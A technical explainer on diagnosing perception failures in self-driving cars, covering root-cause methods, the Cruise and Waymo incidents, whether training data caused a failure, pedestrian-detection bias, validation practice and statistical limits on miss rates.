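| IRCA, from Wang and colleagues | Module outputs, ground truth, software that can run again | Correct the suspect outputs | Faulty modules and their fault modes; F1 of 95.39% on real Autoware faults |
| ROCAS, from Feng and colleagues | Recorded positions, simulator, driving software | Change the scene, then the settings | The triggering object and a setting; the test set has 144 accidents of 12 types |
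| *ACAV* | Accident recordings | Look for causal events in the recording | Causal events in 103 of 110 Apollo recordings |
| HINT, from Zheng and colleagues | Recording, scenario, design documents, source code | Check hypotheses against the records, then compare design with code | The right module for eight of nine real bugs, none in perception |

The percentages are not comparable, because the teams used different failures and counted success differently. An investigator who has enough data to establish the ground truth for a perception failure should start with substitution, because it tests the suspected cause directly. The other methods are more useful for narrowing down the possible causes beforehand.

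### When one network does everything

All these methods rely on the system having separate parts. Some newer driving systems use an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into a steering path or control commands. Zheng and colleagues call this "a different setting" and leave it out of their study.

Such a system may have no object list between the camera and the steering for engineers to correct. They can overwrite the network's internal values, but they don't know what the correct values would be. Some systems also produce a list of objects for a display. If a pedestrian is missing from the display, that does not prove she had no effect on the driving output, because the two outputs may depend on different patterns inside the network.

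Engineers can still change the input, for example by digitally removing the tape from every recorded frame of a sign and checking whether the planned speed changes, much as Feng and colleagues removed the red truck. This identifies the trigger but not a faulty part, because the whole network is the only candidate. Investigators then have to turn sooner to the training data and the release tests.

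Most systems still have some ordinary software around the network, such as an emergency-braking function or a speed limiter, which engineers can test separately. The division can also be a matter of degree. LAV did not use Apollo's kind of message system, but Feng and colleagues separated its modules by hand in about two hours because the code passed intermediate results as named variables.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

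Cruise (2024) published a redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent of the root cause of Cruise's most serious crash. At night in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her roughly six metres.

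An investigator has to explain why the taxi hit the pedestrian and why it moved again with her underneath. Different parts of the system caused these two events.

Exponent calculated that to avoid hitting her, the taxi would have needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had only just landed in its lane. The taxi sent the command to brake 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but it counted the system's failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor.

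That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so a taxi that began braking within about two seconds of that impact would have stopped in time. Exponent argues more convincingly that a human driver would probably not have stopped in time, given normal reaction times at night.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent reading of the same evidence, is more critical. Koopman points out that 4.8 seconds before contact, the taxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with the two colliding. The software checked whether either would get in the taxi's way, but not whether they might hit each other. The perception system was still tracking both at that stage, so this was a weakness in prediction and planning.

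Perception got worse after the Nissan's impact. The system stopped tracking the pedestrian two seconds before the taxi reached her, and recognised her only intermittently from then on. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent determined that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked her. That finding fits about the first 36 seconds but not the last two.

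Exponent ruled out the intermittent recognition as the cause of the dragging. After a collision, the software treats anything that isn't a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so a steady label of "pedestrian" would not have changed its response.

Exponent traced the taxi's second movement to an inaccurate track of the pedestrian's position, which led the collision-detection software to classify the impact as a side collision. The taxi was programmed to respond to a side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane and did not need to move, but its map had the lane edge mislabelled, so the software did not classify its position as a valid place to stop.

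On this account, the taxi should have stayed where it was if either the collision type or the map label had been correct. Investigators who looked only at the detector would have found neither error.

The sensors had captured enough to show that something was wrong. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Koopman says the taxi's own body hid much of her from its lidar around the moment of impact. The taxi finally stopped because her body resisted its movement, which caused a mismatch between its wheel speeds. The software treated this as a vehicle problem and still did not recognise that a person was trapped.

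Exponent, the firm Cruise hired to investigate, found no hardware or software failure, as Koopman notes. Koopman relied on Exponent's report, so outsiders have only one technical investigation to draw on. The report's timings come from the taxi's data and are probably reliable. Its judgements about what the taxi could have avoided deserve more caution, especially because many of the supporting pages are blacked out.

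### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo submitted the report on 6 May, and the recall covers 3,791 driving systems. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* reports that the incident happened in San Antonio and that nobody was injured.

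NHTSA (2026) summarised the problem as software that may let the vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water. An investigator who asked only whether the taxi had detected the hazard would have found that it had, and might have ruled out perception too quickly, because detecting water and judging its depth are separate tasks. The perception system may have detected the flood but underestimated its depth, which would be a parameter error. Or it may have estimated the depth accurately, or reported it as unknown, and the planning software may have had a rule to slow down in such cases when it should have stopped.

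Engineers could distinguish between these explanations with a substitution test, replaying the approach with the perception output corrected to "flooded, too deep to cross". If the software then planned a stop, the problem would be the missing information about depth. If it still planned to drive through slowly, the fault would be in planning. Waymo's description of the defect fits the planning explanation better, since it says that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting such a flood. But the company left the form's section on the cause blank.

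As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and added weather-related restrictions to keep its cars away from faster roads when they might flood. In early May it was still developing a permanent fix. Keeping the cars away from floods reduces the danger whichever module was at fault, so even complete success wouldn't show why the taxi drove into the water either.

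## Testing whether the training data caused the failure

To show that the training data caused a failure, investigators need evidence that the same network would have avoided it if trained on better data. Finding something the training set lacked is not enough, because engineers can almost always find such a gap after a failure. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with a blue umbrella, and no training image contains one. The umbrella may be irrelevant, since networks often handle objects that were absent from their training data, and the pedestrian may also have been far away, half hidden or badly lit.

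### Four problems with training data

The most obvious problem is a case missing from the training data. The network may fail to detect a kind of object that was not in the data, or classify it as whatever it most resembles. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* that even millions of miles of recorded driving leave such gaps, because unusual combinations of weather, light and surroundings are numerous but individually rare.

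A poor sensor can cause the same miss. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) points out that an ordinary camera may not capture a pedestrian clearly at night, in glare or in fog. More training images from that camera won't add details it can't record. A thermal camera may help, but a detector that uses its images also needs balanced training data. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites earlier work that attributed poor generalisation in such detectors to dataset imbalance.

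A slow computer is harder to spot because the failures it causes can look like gaps in the training data. A system that receives ten lidar scans a second has 100 milliseconds to process each one and drops any scan that takes longer. *ADPerf*, by Pham, Costa and colleagues, altered lidar scans so that the software would report more objects, which raised the average detection time by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the percentage of dropped frames by 9%. Crowded scenes are also rare in the data. When the researchers played recorded drives to Apollo, it detected more than 50 obstacles in under 0.3% of nearly 300,000 scans. If a system misses a pedestrian in a dense crowd, engineers can replay the scan with no time limit to check whether the computer ran out of time.

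A detector usually has a higher error rate on an under-represented group, one that appears in the training set but not often, though it still detects many members of that group correctly. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) separates two reasons for this. With fewer examples, the network has less evidence about which patterns will hold for new members of the group. Training also adds up the error over all examples, so a group 3.5 times as large can have up to 3.5 times as much effect on the network's weights. Engineers can reduce the second effect without collecting new images by counting each example from the smaller group more heavily in that sum. But a group can also have a high error rate because it is harder to detect, as children are when they take up fewer pixels.

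Wrong labels tend to cause consistent errors. If annotators labelled several taped 30 signs as 80, the network learned to misread them. If they forgot to draw a box around a pedestrian, training treated her as background and penalised the network for detecting her. Someone may also have planted wrong labels deliberately. Alternatively, the label used to judge the network may be wrong. Wilson and colleagues give an example of labels that are inconsistent rather than wrong. In MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, a box around a person generally leaves out an umbrella or suitcase, while in the driving dataset BDD100K it often includes them. A detector that has learned MS COCO's convention perfectly can therefore still be marked down on BDD100K.

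The fourth problem is a misleading correlation between an object and its background. If nearly every 80 sign in the training set stood beside a crash barrier, the network may use the barrier as evidence for 80. It will then do worst when an ordinary object appears in an unusual place. A new background can also cause a miss simply because it is the same colour as the object.

Zarei and colleagues tested how the background affects a detector. They cut a vehicle out of a photograph, left its pixels unchanged, and used an image generator to paint a new scene around it. At each step they adjusted the generator to increase the detector's error. In 6.58% of the resulting images, the detector missed the object, misclassified it or reported something that wasn't there.

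Because the vehicle stayed the same, this is better evidence of a background effect than a heatmap of the regions that influenced the network. But a car photographed in daylight keeps its daylight colours when the generator creates a night scene around it, so some failures may come from a mismatch that wouldn't occur on a real road. The percentage also doesn't measure how often cars fail on the road, because the researchers were steering the generator towards failures. It corresponds to five of the 76 car images they compared, a small sample.

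### From similar examples to retraining

Engineers can begin by finding the training examples most similar to the scene where perception failed. Near its final step, a network represents each region of the image as a long list of numbers, and regions that it processes similarly have similar lists. Engineers retrieve, say, the 100 training regions whose lists are closest to that of the taped sign. If 97 of them are clean 80 signs, the network was grouping the taped 30 with the 80s. The training set may still contain other taped 30s, because the network may have given them quite different lists. To get a better idea of what the set contains, engineers can repeat the search with a different network or search for signs that annotators tagged as damaged.

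They should then check the labels of those examples by having two people label each one independently, without seeing the original label or the network's output. Percentage agreement is misleading when one answer is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, *κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If 97% of pedestrians are adults, two people who guessed at random in that proportion would agree about 94% of the time, so an observed agreement of 97% gives a kappa of only about 0.48. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) reports a good kappa, between 0.83 and 0.93, for two annotators who sorted pedestrians into adults and children.

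Every large training set contains some wrong labels, so investigators should compare the error rate among the similar examples with the rate in a random sample of the whole set.

The third test is to measure the network's error rate on the slice that contains the failure, using images the network did not train on. If the release tests did not include that slice, that is a separate validation failure. Suppose the engineers collect 40 signs with tape or stickers on them and the network misreads six, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. If the network also misreads 100 of 10,000 clean signs, or 1%, the interval is 0.8% to 1.2%. The network is clearly worse on signs with tape or stickers, but 40 signs are too few to say by how much. Engineers should count signs rather than video frames, because 25 frames of one sign are not 25 independent tests.

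Investigators should also use the car's own confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) report that the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians with no threshold and 61% with a threshold of 0.75.

Even a large gap can also fail a significance test if the slice is small. Li and colleagues report that three of their four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer showed significant age bias in rain. Yet across all eight of their detectors, the gap between children and adults averaged 21.6 percentage points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain was a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rain sample had only about 20 children.

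Training-data attribution, the fourth test, estimates which training examples pushed the network towards its wrong output. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of how much the error on that example would change if each weight increased slightly. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces that error. If *g* is the gradient for a training example, *h* is the gradient for the failed scene with its correct label, and *η* is the step size, the step changes the error on the failed scene by approximately −*η*(*g*·*h*), where *g*·*h* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

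Engineers add up these changes over copies of the network saved during training. A negative total means the example helped the network read the taped sign as 30, and a positive total means it made the error worse. The most harmful examples might be 80 signs with a shadow on the left side or taped 30s with the wrong label, and either would be a useful lead. However, the calculation uses only a few points in a long training run and ignores how one example changes the effect of later ones. It also ranks only examples in the training set, so it can't identify a missing case.

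All four tests can succeed without showing that the training data caused the failure. Even if the training set lacks taped signs and the network misreads them, it might misread them just as often after training on thousands, perhaps because the camera's resolution is too low. To test this directly, engineers add the examples they suspect are missing, train the same network design again with the same settings and number of steps, and run the failed scene through the new version.

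One retrained network is not enough. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so two networks with identical data will differ slightly, and a borderline sign may change from 80 to 30 by luck. Engineers also need a control group, because 2,000 extra images of any kind might improve the network. This table shows an invented experiment in which they train ten networks on each version of the data:

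| Training set | Networks that read the failed sign as 30 | Average score on 200 other taped signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 10 | 61% |
| Original plus 2,000 clean signs | 2 of 10 | 63% |
| Original plus 2,000 dirty or faded signs | 6 of 10 | 80% |
| Original plus 2,000 taped signs | 9 of 10 | 92% |

Adding clean signs barely helps, so the improvement in the last row isn't due to the number of images. Adding dirty and faded signs without any tape produces more than half of that improvement, which suggests that the original set had too few signs with part of a digit obscured. The engineers would have to keep every image of the failed sign out of the additions, since otherwise the network might memorise it.

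This experiment could still give a misleading result. If the taped signs came from a newer camera, sharper images might explain the improvement. If most of them were 30-limit signs from town centres, the network might just have become more likely to answer "30" when in doubt. Testing it on taped 80-limit signs would show whether this had happened. As with a substitution test, success doesn't rule out other repairs, because a network can learn to cope with images from a dirty lens when the lens should have been cleaned instead.

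### How car size explained a drop in accuracy

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) shows how to work through such a diagnosis. Wang, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind IRCA) trained lidar detectors on KITTI, a dataset from the area around Karlsruhe, and tested them on American data from Waymo. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. A detection counted only if the volume shared by its box and the true box was at least 70% of the volume the two boxes covered together.

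On the easiest cases, a detector trained on Waymo's own data scored 85.3, while the one trained on KITTI scored 11.9. The gap had many possible causes, because the datasets differ in their lidar sensors, roads, weather and times of day as well as their cars.

The researchers first tested whether the detectors were missing cars or drawing poor boxes around them. They ran detectors trained on each of the other datasets on KITTI and lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes. When the requirement fell below 40%, these detectors did about as well as one trained on KITTI, so they were finding the cars but drawing boxes that didn't fit.

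The researchers then replaced the size of each detected box with the car's true size, leaving its position and angle unchanged. The KITTI detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, so most of the loss was due to wrong sizes. The size errors made sense because the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, while the best-selling car in Germany was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf. Lidar reaches only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training set.

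To test the training data, they calculated the average difference in height, width and length between the cars in the two datasets. They enlarged the cars in the German scenes by that amount, stretching both the labelled boxes and the lidar points inside them, and trained the detector a little further on the altered scenes. The table gives its score on Waymo's easiest cases in 3D and from a bird's-eye view, which ignores height.

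| Detector | Bird's-eye score | 3D score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| Same, with the average size difference added to its output boxes | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| Same, with further training on enlarged German cars | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| Same, with further training on 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |
| Trained on Waymo | 90.1 | 85.3 |

Enlarging the cars recovered 88% of the accuracy lost in bird's-eye view but only 56% of the accuracy lost in 3D. The researchers call car size the dominant factor, which is fair for the bird's-eye score but somewhat overstated for the 3D score. When a detector trained on KITTI was tested on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, the same correction raised its 3D score only from 13.3 to 23.9. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 38.1. Resizing cars can't make up for the difference in lidar, which has half as many beams in nuScenes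 as in KITTI.

Using ten Waymo scenes produced a better detector than enlarging the cars in the German data did, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The Waymo scenes differed from the German data in sensors, roads and labelling habits as well as car size, and any of these could have produced the gain. Enlarging the German cars changed only their size. The Waymo scenes are therefore more useful for repairing the detector, but an engineer diagnosing the failure should start with the enlarged cars.

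### Do detectors miss some pedestrians more than others?

Researchers have looked for under-represented groups mostly among pedestrians. The best-known claim is that detectors do worse on people with darker skin, but the evidence is mixed.

Wilson and colleagues paid online workers to sort pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter and darker skin types. They used only large images, mostly of people close to the car, because the workers often disagreed about small ones. Then they tested eight detectors trained on MS COCO. When a box had to overlap the true one by 75%, average precision was 67.1 for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9 for darker-skinned ones. At 50% overlap, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors were therefore finding both groups about equally often but drawing less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, which would be a parameter error rather than a missing obstacle.

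The test set had 387 lighter-skinned pedestrians and only 100 darker-skinned ones. The researchers calculated that the score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points, more than the gap between the two groups' scores. They argue that the result is unlikely to be spurious because it recurred across models and training settings, and on the larger training set. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, since all eight were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned pedestrians.

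The study also checked other explanations for the gap. The gap remained when partly hidden pedestrians were excluded. It was present by day and reversed at night, though the night sample had only 15 darker-skinned people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the study as finding 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light, but 2.8 points is the gap for one of the study's detectors across day and night combined.

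Lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned ones by about 3.5 to 1 in BDD100K's training images. To test whether this imbalance mattered, Wilson and colleagues gave darker-skinned pedestrians several different weights in training and retrained a detector ten times with each. Tripling the weight raised the score at 75% overlap for both groups, from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned ones. The gap narrowed by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs, so the result is not strong evidence that the imbalance caused the gap.

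Li and colleagues first reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often, by 7.5 percentage points. The later version of their paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, gives average miss rates of 29.7% for darker skin and 30.2% for lighter skin, which is not a significant difference. Three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. An article by King's College London, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, still reports the original finding.

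The revised result is compatible with that of Wilson and colleagues, who also found almost no gap when a pedestrian counted as detected at 50% overlap, the threshold Li and colleagues used. An investigator shouldn't assume that skin tone explains a missed pedestrian without testing the detector involved.

The evidence on age is much more consistent. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested 24 leading detectors of the time, and all missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues found the same with eight newer detectors on four street-image datasets. The average miss rate was 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

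It is less clear that a shortage of children in the training data is responsible. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they are smaller, and show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. Size alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a detector misses 10% of large figures and 50% of small ones, whatever their age. If 80% of adults but only 30% of children appear large in the images, it will miss 18% of adults and 38% of children.

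Engineers could compare detection rates for children and adults whose images are the same height in pixels. If the gap disappeared, a sharper camera or more training on small figures would probably help more than adding pictures of children. But this comparison matches nearby children with more distant adults. To find out whether children are in greater danger, engineers would need to compare people at the same distance, because a child's smaller image is part of the risk.

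Li and colleagues also tested for the effect of imbalance by removing up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the gap stayed about the same. This shows that their measurement was stable, but it doesn't show how the detectors would have performed if they had been trained on more children.

The same study compared day and night. These are average miss rates for the eight detectors:

| Pedestrians | Day | Night |
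|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Women and men had almost equal miss rates by day, but at night six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often. Brandão had found no significant difference by gender. Someone who compared women and men in the newer data without separating day from night would also have found no notable difference, because the average gap was just 1.2 points.

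The averages don't show a possible sign of missing training data. In tests by Li and colleagues, the miss rate for adults rose at night from 4.5% to 7.3% for Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, and from 26.5% to 65.1% for ALFNet, a specialised pedestrian detector. The version of ALFNet that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used was trained on CityPersons, a dataset of daytime images. If Li and colleagues used the same version, the lack of night scenes would be a good candidate for the cause. The two detectors also differ in design, so testing this would require retraining ALFNet with night images added.

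In the largest of these studies, which looked at posture, Khoshkdahan and colleagues scored eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, with a confidence threshold of 0.25. On average, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart or knees bent, by 6.8 percentage points. They missed people seen from the side more often than those seen from behind, by 6.3 points, which is worrying because people crossing the road are usually side-on to the car. A parked car hides the lower body of a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, and hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

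Size doesn't explain these gaps. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, every gap kept the same direction. Rarity doesn't fully explain them either. The detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with a bent elbow, even though straight arms were three times as common. But those proportions come from the test images, and the detectors had learned from other datasets, which may have had a different mix. The researchers also analysed posture and hidden joints separately, so occlusion could still explain some of the difference between postures.

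Fine-tuning one general-purpose detector on CityPersons came close to a retraining test. At a threshold of 0.75, it reduced the gap between standing and walking postures from 12.6 to 6.8 points but increased the gap between side and rear views from 7.7 to 11.5. An engineer investigating a missed pedestrian who checked only the posture gap would have concluded that the new data had fixed the problem.

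Unequal treatment of pedestrians can also arise after perception. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* tests general-purpose AI models for the racial and gender bias that human drivers are known to show when deciding whether to yield. If a car failed to yield to someone it had correctly detected, more images of similar people in the detector's training set wouldn't have helped.

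None of the pedestrian studies tested a production car. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, told King's College London that manufacturers do not release details of their pedestrian-detection software. She was "quite sure" that their software has the same problems, because they usually build on the same open-source systems. That is a reason to test production cars, but a manufacturer may retrain an open-source detector on far more data and combine it with radar or lidar. Only the manufacturer, or an investigator with access to its software and training data, can find out whether the problems remain.

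## Testing whether validation should have caught the failure

Once investigators know what is wrong with a detector, they still have to explain why the manufacturer released it. They examine validation, the testing a manufacturer does to decide whether a version is fit to release, and look for the check that should have caught the weakness (the escape point). If they don't find it, the manufacturer may fix this detector but later release another weak one that validation misses for the same reason.

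### From the test plan to the release decision

Investigators first establish whether the manufacturer included the condition in the operational design domain, then whether its test plan covered that condition, and then what happened to the test.

| What the records show | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The condition was outside the operational design domain | The escape point is the check that should have kept the system off or returned control to the driver |
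| It was inside, but not in the test plan | The planners overlooked it or judged it unimportant |
| It was in the plan, but nobody ran the test | Somebody released the version with the test outstanding |
| The version failed the test and the company released it anyway | The escape point is the release decision, not the test |
| The version passed | The test was too weak, the failure is too rare for a reasonable test to find, or something changed after release |

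The operational design domain has to come from a document written before the failure, since the manufacturer could otherwise exclude the conditions in which the car failed. With driver assistance, the official limits may also differ from the advertised ones. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA quotes a company post saying that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". Outsiders often can't check whether a car was within its official limits, because companies can withhold that part of a crash report. Tesla withheld it after a fatal crash in Naples, Florida, on 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* (2026).

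Releasing a version that failed a test is not necessarily negligent, because every detector fails some tests and engineers may accept a weakness that another part of the system covers. In the taped-sign case, they might have accepted that the camera misreads damaged signs because the map supplied the correct limit. That would have been reasonable until an update gave the camera priority over the map. Investigators should find out which safeguard the team was relying on and whether anyone tested it.

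If a test was missing, investigators can build it now and run the released version through it. They collect new scenes with the same condition, leave out the scene of the failure, and apply the pass mark that the manufacturer used at the time. If the version passes, the missing test was not the escape point, because adding it would not have stopped the release. If the version fails, investigators still need to ask whether the manufacturer would have acted on the result. The best evidence is how it responded to similar failures.

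The new test should also be no larger than one a manufacturer would realistically have run. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in low sun, a test with 20 such pedestrians has a 36% chance of showing no misses. With 60 pedestrians, that chance falls below 5%.

### Judging the plan without hindsight

After a car has hit a dusty white truck at sunset, anyone can specify the test that would have caught the failure. Before the crash, the validation planners had to choose among thousands of equally specific scenes. Investigators should therefore describe the condition as broadly as a planner would have, for example "vehicle ahead, low sun".

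Investigators can then give the design documents, as they stood at release, to several engineers who have not heard about the failure, and ask each to list the 50 conditions they would test first. If most of them include low sun, it is fair to conclude that the manufacturer should have included it. If none does, the test plan still had a gap, but it would be unfair to call the plan careless.

How often a condition occurs is a useful check on the engineers' judgement of whether it was foreseeable. Drivers face a low sun on many clear mornings and evenings, so no manufacturer can call it unforeseeable. A mattress sliding off a lorry in front of the car is much rarer, although a good validation plan would include some unexpected objects. Bug reports, complaints and near misses from before the release are stronger evidence, because they show what the manufacturer already knew.

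### What the safety standards ask for

Published standards also help with hindsight, because they record what the industry expected before the failure. Three of them are relevant to perception.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 covers hazards in systems with no broken parts. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to identify the system's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, set criteria for acceptable risk, and test the known hazardous scenarios. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long drives on varied roads, and keep monitoring the system after release.

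ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers should specify what a dataset must contain, check that it does, keep the test data independent of the training data, and give a reasoned argument that the remaining errors are acceptable. The dataset specification is the most useful of these documents for an investigator because it shows whether the plan was inadequate or was not carried out. For example, the specification may never have mentioned low sun, or it may have called for 5,000 low-sun images when the test set had only 40.

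UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it applies to robotaxis but not to Level 2 systems. Its third edition dates from 2023. It requires a safety case, which is a structured set of claims about why the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each. It also lists many topics that the safety case must address, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient one.

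None of the three sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians in glare. The manufacturer chooses the figure and has to justify it, so a company can follow every step and still choose badly. US law does not require car companies to follow any of them.

### How a weak detector passes its tests

A camera that records 25 frames a second produces long runs of nearly identical images. If engineers shuffle all the frames and set aside a tenth for testing, 99% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The network can then score well on scenes it has practically memorised. Engineers avoid this by keeping all the frames from each drive, or better still each location, on one side of the split. Investigators can check for the problem by finding the most similar training image for each test image and scoring the network again without the near-duplicates. A drop in accuracy,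 say from 99% to 91%, means the near-duplicates inflated the original score.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If engineers have compared 50 versions on the same images and kept the one that scored best, that version may perform better on those images than on the road.

An average can hide a small group of bad results. Suppose the release tests for the taped-sign case contained 19,800 clean signs and 200 with tape or stickers, and the network misread 1% of the clean signs and 15% of the altered ones. Its overall error rate would be 1.14%, so it would pass a test that allowed an error rate of up to 1.5%. Scoring the 200 altered signs separately would reveal the 15% error rate.

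Scoring each condition separately may still not be enough, because conditions can occur together. Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and a low sun had the greatest effect on five off-the-shelf detectors, and that performance dropped when bad weather coincided with problems such as partly hidden objects. A detector could pass one test in fog and another with partly hidden objects, then fail when both occurred at once. Ten conditions make 45 pairs, so planners can't give every pair equal attention. The detectors in the study were trained on everyday photographs rather than driving data, so the conditions that most affect a production system might be different.

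Simulation makes rare conditions easy to test, but a simulated camera has only the defects its developers programmed. Real low sun can overexpose part of the image, scatter off dirt on the windscreen and create streaks of flare. A simulator that only lowers the sun and lengthens the shadows gives the detector a much easier image. Vassilev and colleagues did most of their tests in simulation and compared the findings qualitatively with recordings from a test vehicle. An investigator can go further by filming a target on a test track at sunrise with the production camera and recreating the same approach in the simulator. If the detector detects the target at 80 metres in the simulator but at 35 metres on the track, passing simulated glare tests was weak evidence of safety.

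Finally, a detector can score well on a standard measure and still cause a crash. Suppose another car is visible for 20 seconds at ten frames a second, and the detector misses it in 15 of the 200 frames. The detection rate is 92.5% wherever the misses fall. The tracker will probably bridge the gaps if the misses are scattered, but if they are consecutive, the car disappears from the system's output for a second and a half, perhaps just when the planning software needs to brake.

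In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such cases in a simulator. They started with perfect perception and deleted one vehicle at a time from the object list to see which deletions led to a collision. They shortened each of those deletions until it was just long enough to cause the collision. They then restored detections at random, with small errors in position and angle, and kept each change that raised the detection score without preventing the collision.

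The researchers found high-scoring errors that caused both of the planning systems they tested to fail. One of their measures adds a penalty for the longest continuous miss, which makes it a better guide than a plain average because their tracker deleted any object that had gone undetected for a second. They also found that slightly changing a harmful error would often have made it harmless, so random testing could easily overlook the harmful ones. But the researchers searched for these errors deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often a real detector makes them.

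A more useful measure is whether the detector finds the object early enough for the car to stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as *sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*), where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. They count perception as safe only if the detector's confidence is above the threshold while the car is farther from the object than its stopping distance. With a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance at 65 mph is 87 metres on dry asphalt and 204 metres on wet asphalt.

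### How many encounters without a miss are enough?

When a manufacturer reports that its detector never missed a pedestrian in testing, investigators should ask how many pedestrians it encountered. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For large *n*, the rule of three closely approximates this rate as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

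If a test covers 30,000 independent encounters with no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't establish that. Reaching the same limit takes about 47,400 encounters if there is one miss and about 63,000 if there are two.

The rule applies only to the conditions in the test. If just 60 of the 30,000 encounters took place in glare, the limit on the miss rate in glare is 3/60, or 1 in 20. A system that misses one pedestrian in 25 in glare would have about a 9% chance of showing no misses in those 60 encounters.

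The encounters also have to be independent. If the 30,000 "encounters" are video frames, with 25 of each pedestrian, the test contains only 1,200 people and the limit rises to 1 in 400. The limit should be higher still if most of them were crossing the same street at the same time of day. Similarly, if engineers find one miss, fix it and rerun the same recordings, the second result will look perfect partly because they designed the repair around those recordings. They need new recordings to make the calculation valid again.

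A limit of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. If each car in a fleet of 100,000 encounters one pedestrian in glare a day, that limit would allow ten misses daily. Most might last a fraction of a second and do no harm, which is another reason to measure how late detections are, as well as whether they occur.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021, Tesla began to phase out radar and rely on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA, the company also developed a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when conditions are impairing the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla installed it in new and existing cars through a software update. Validation therefore had to cover both detecting objects in poor visibility and recognising when the cameras could no longer do so.

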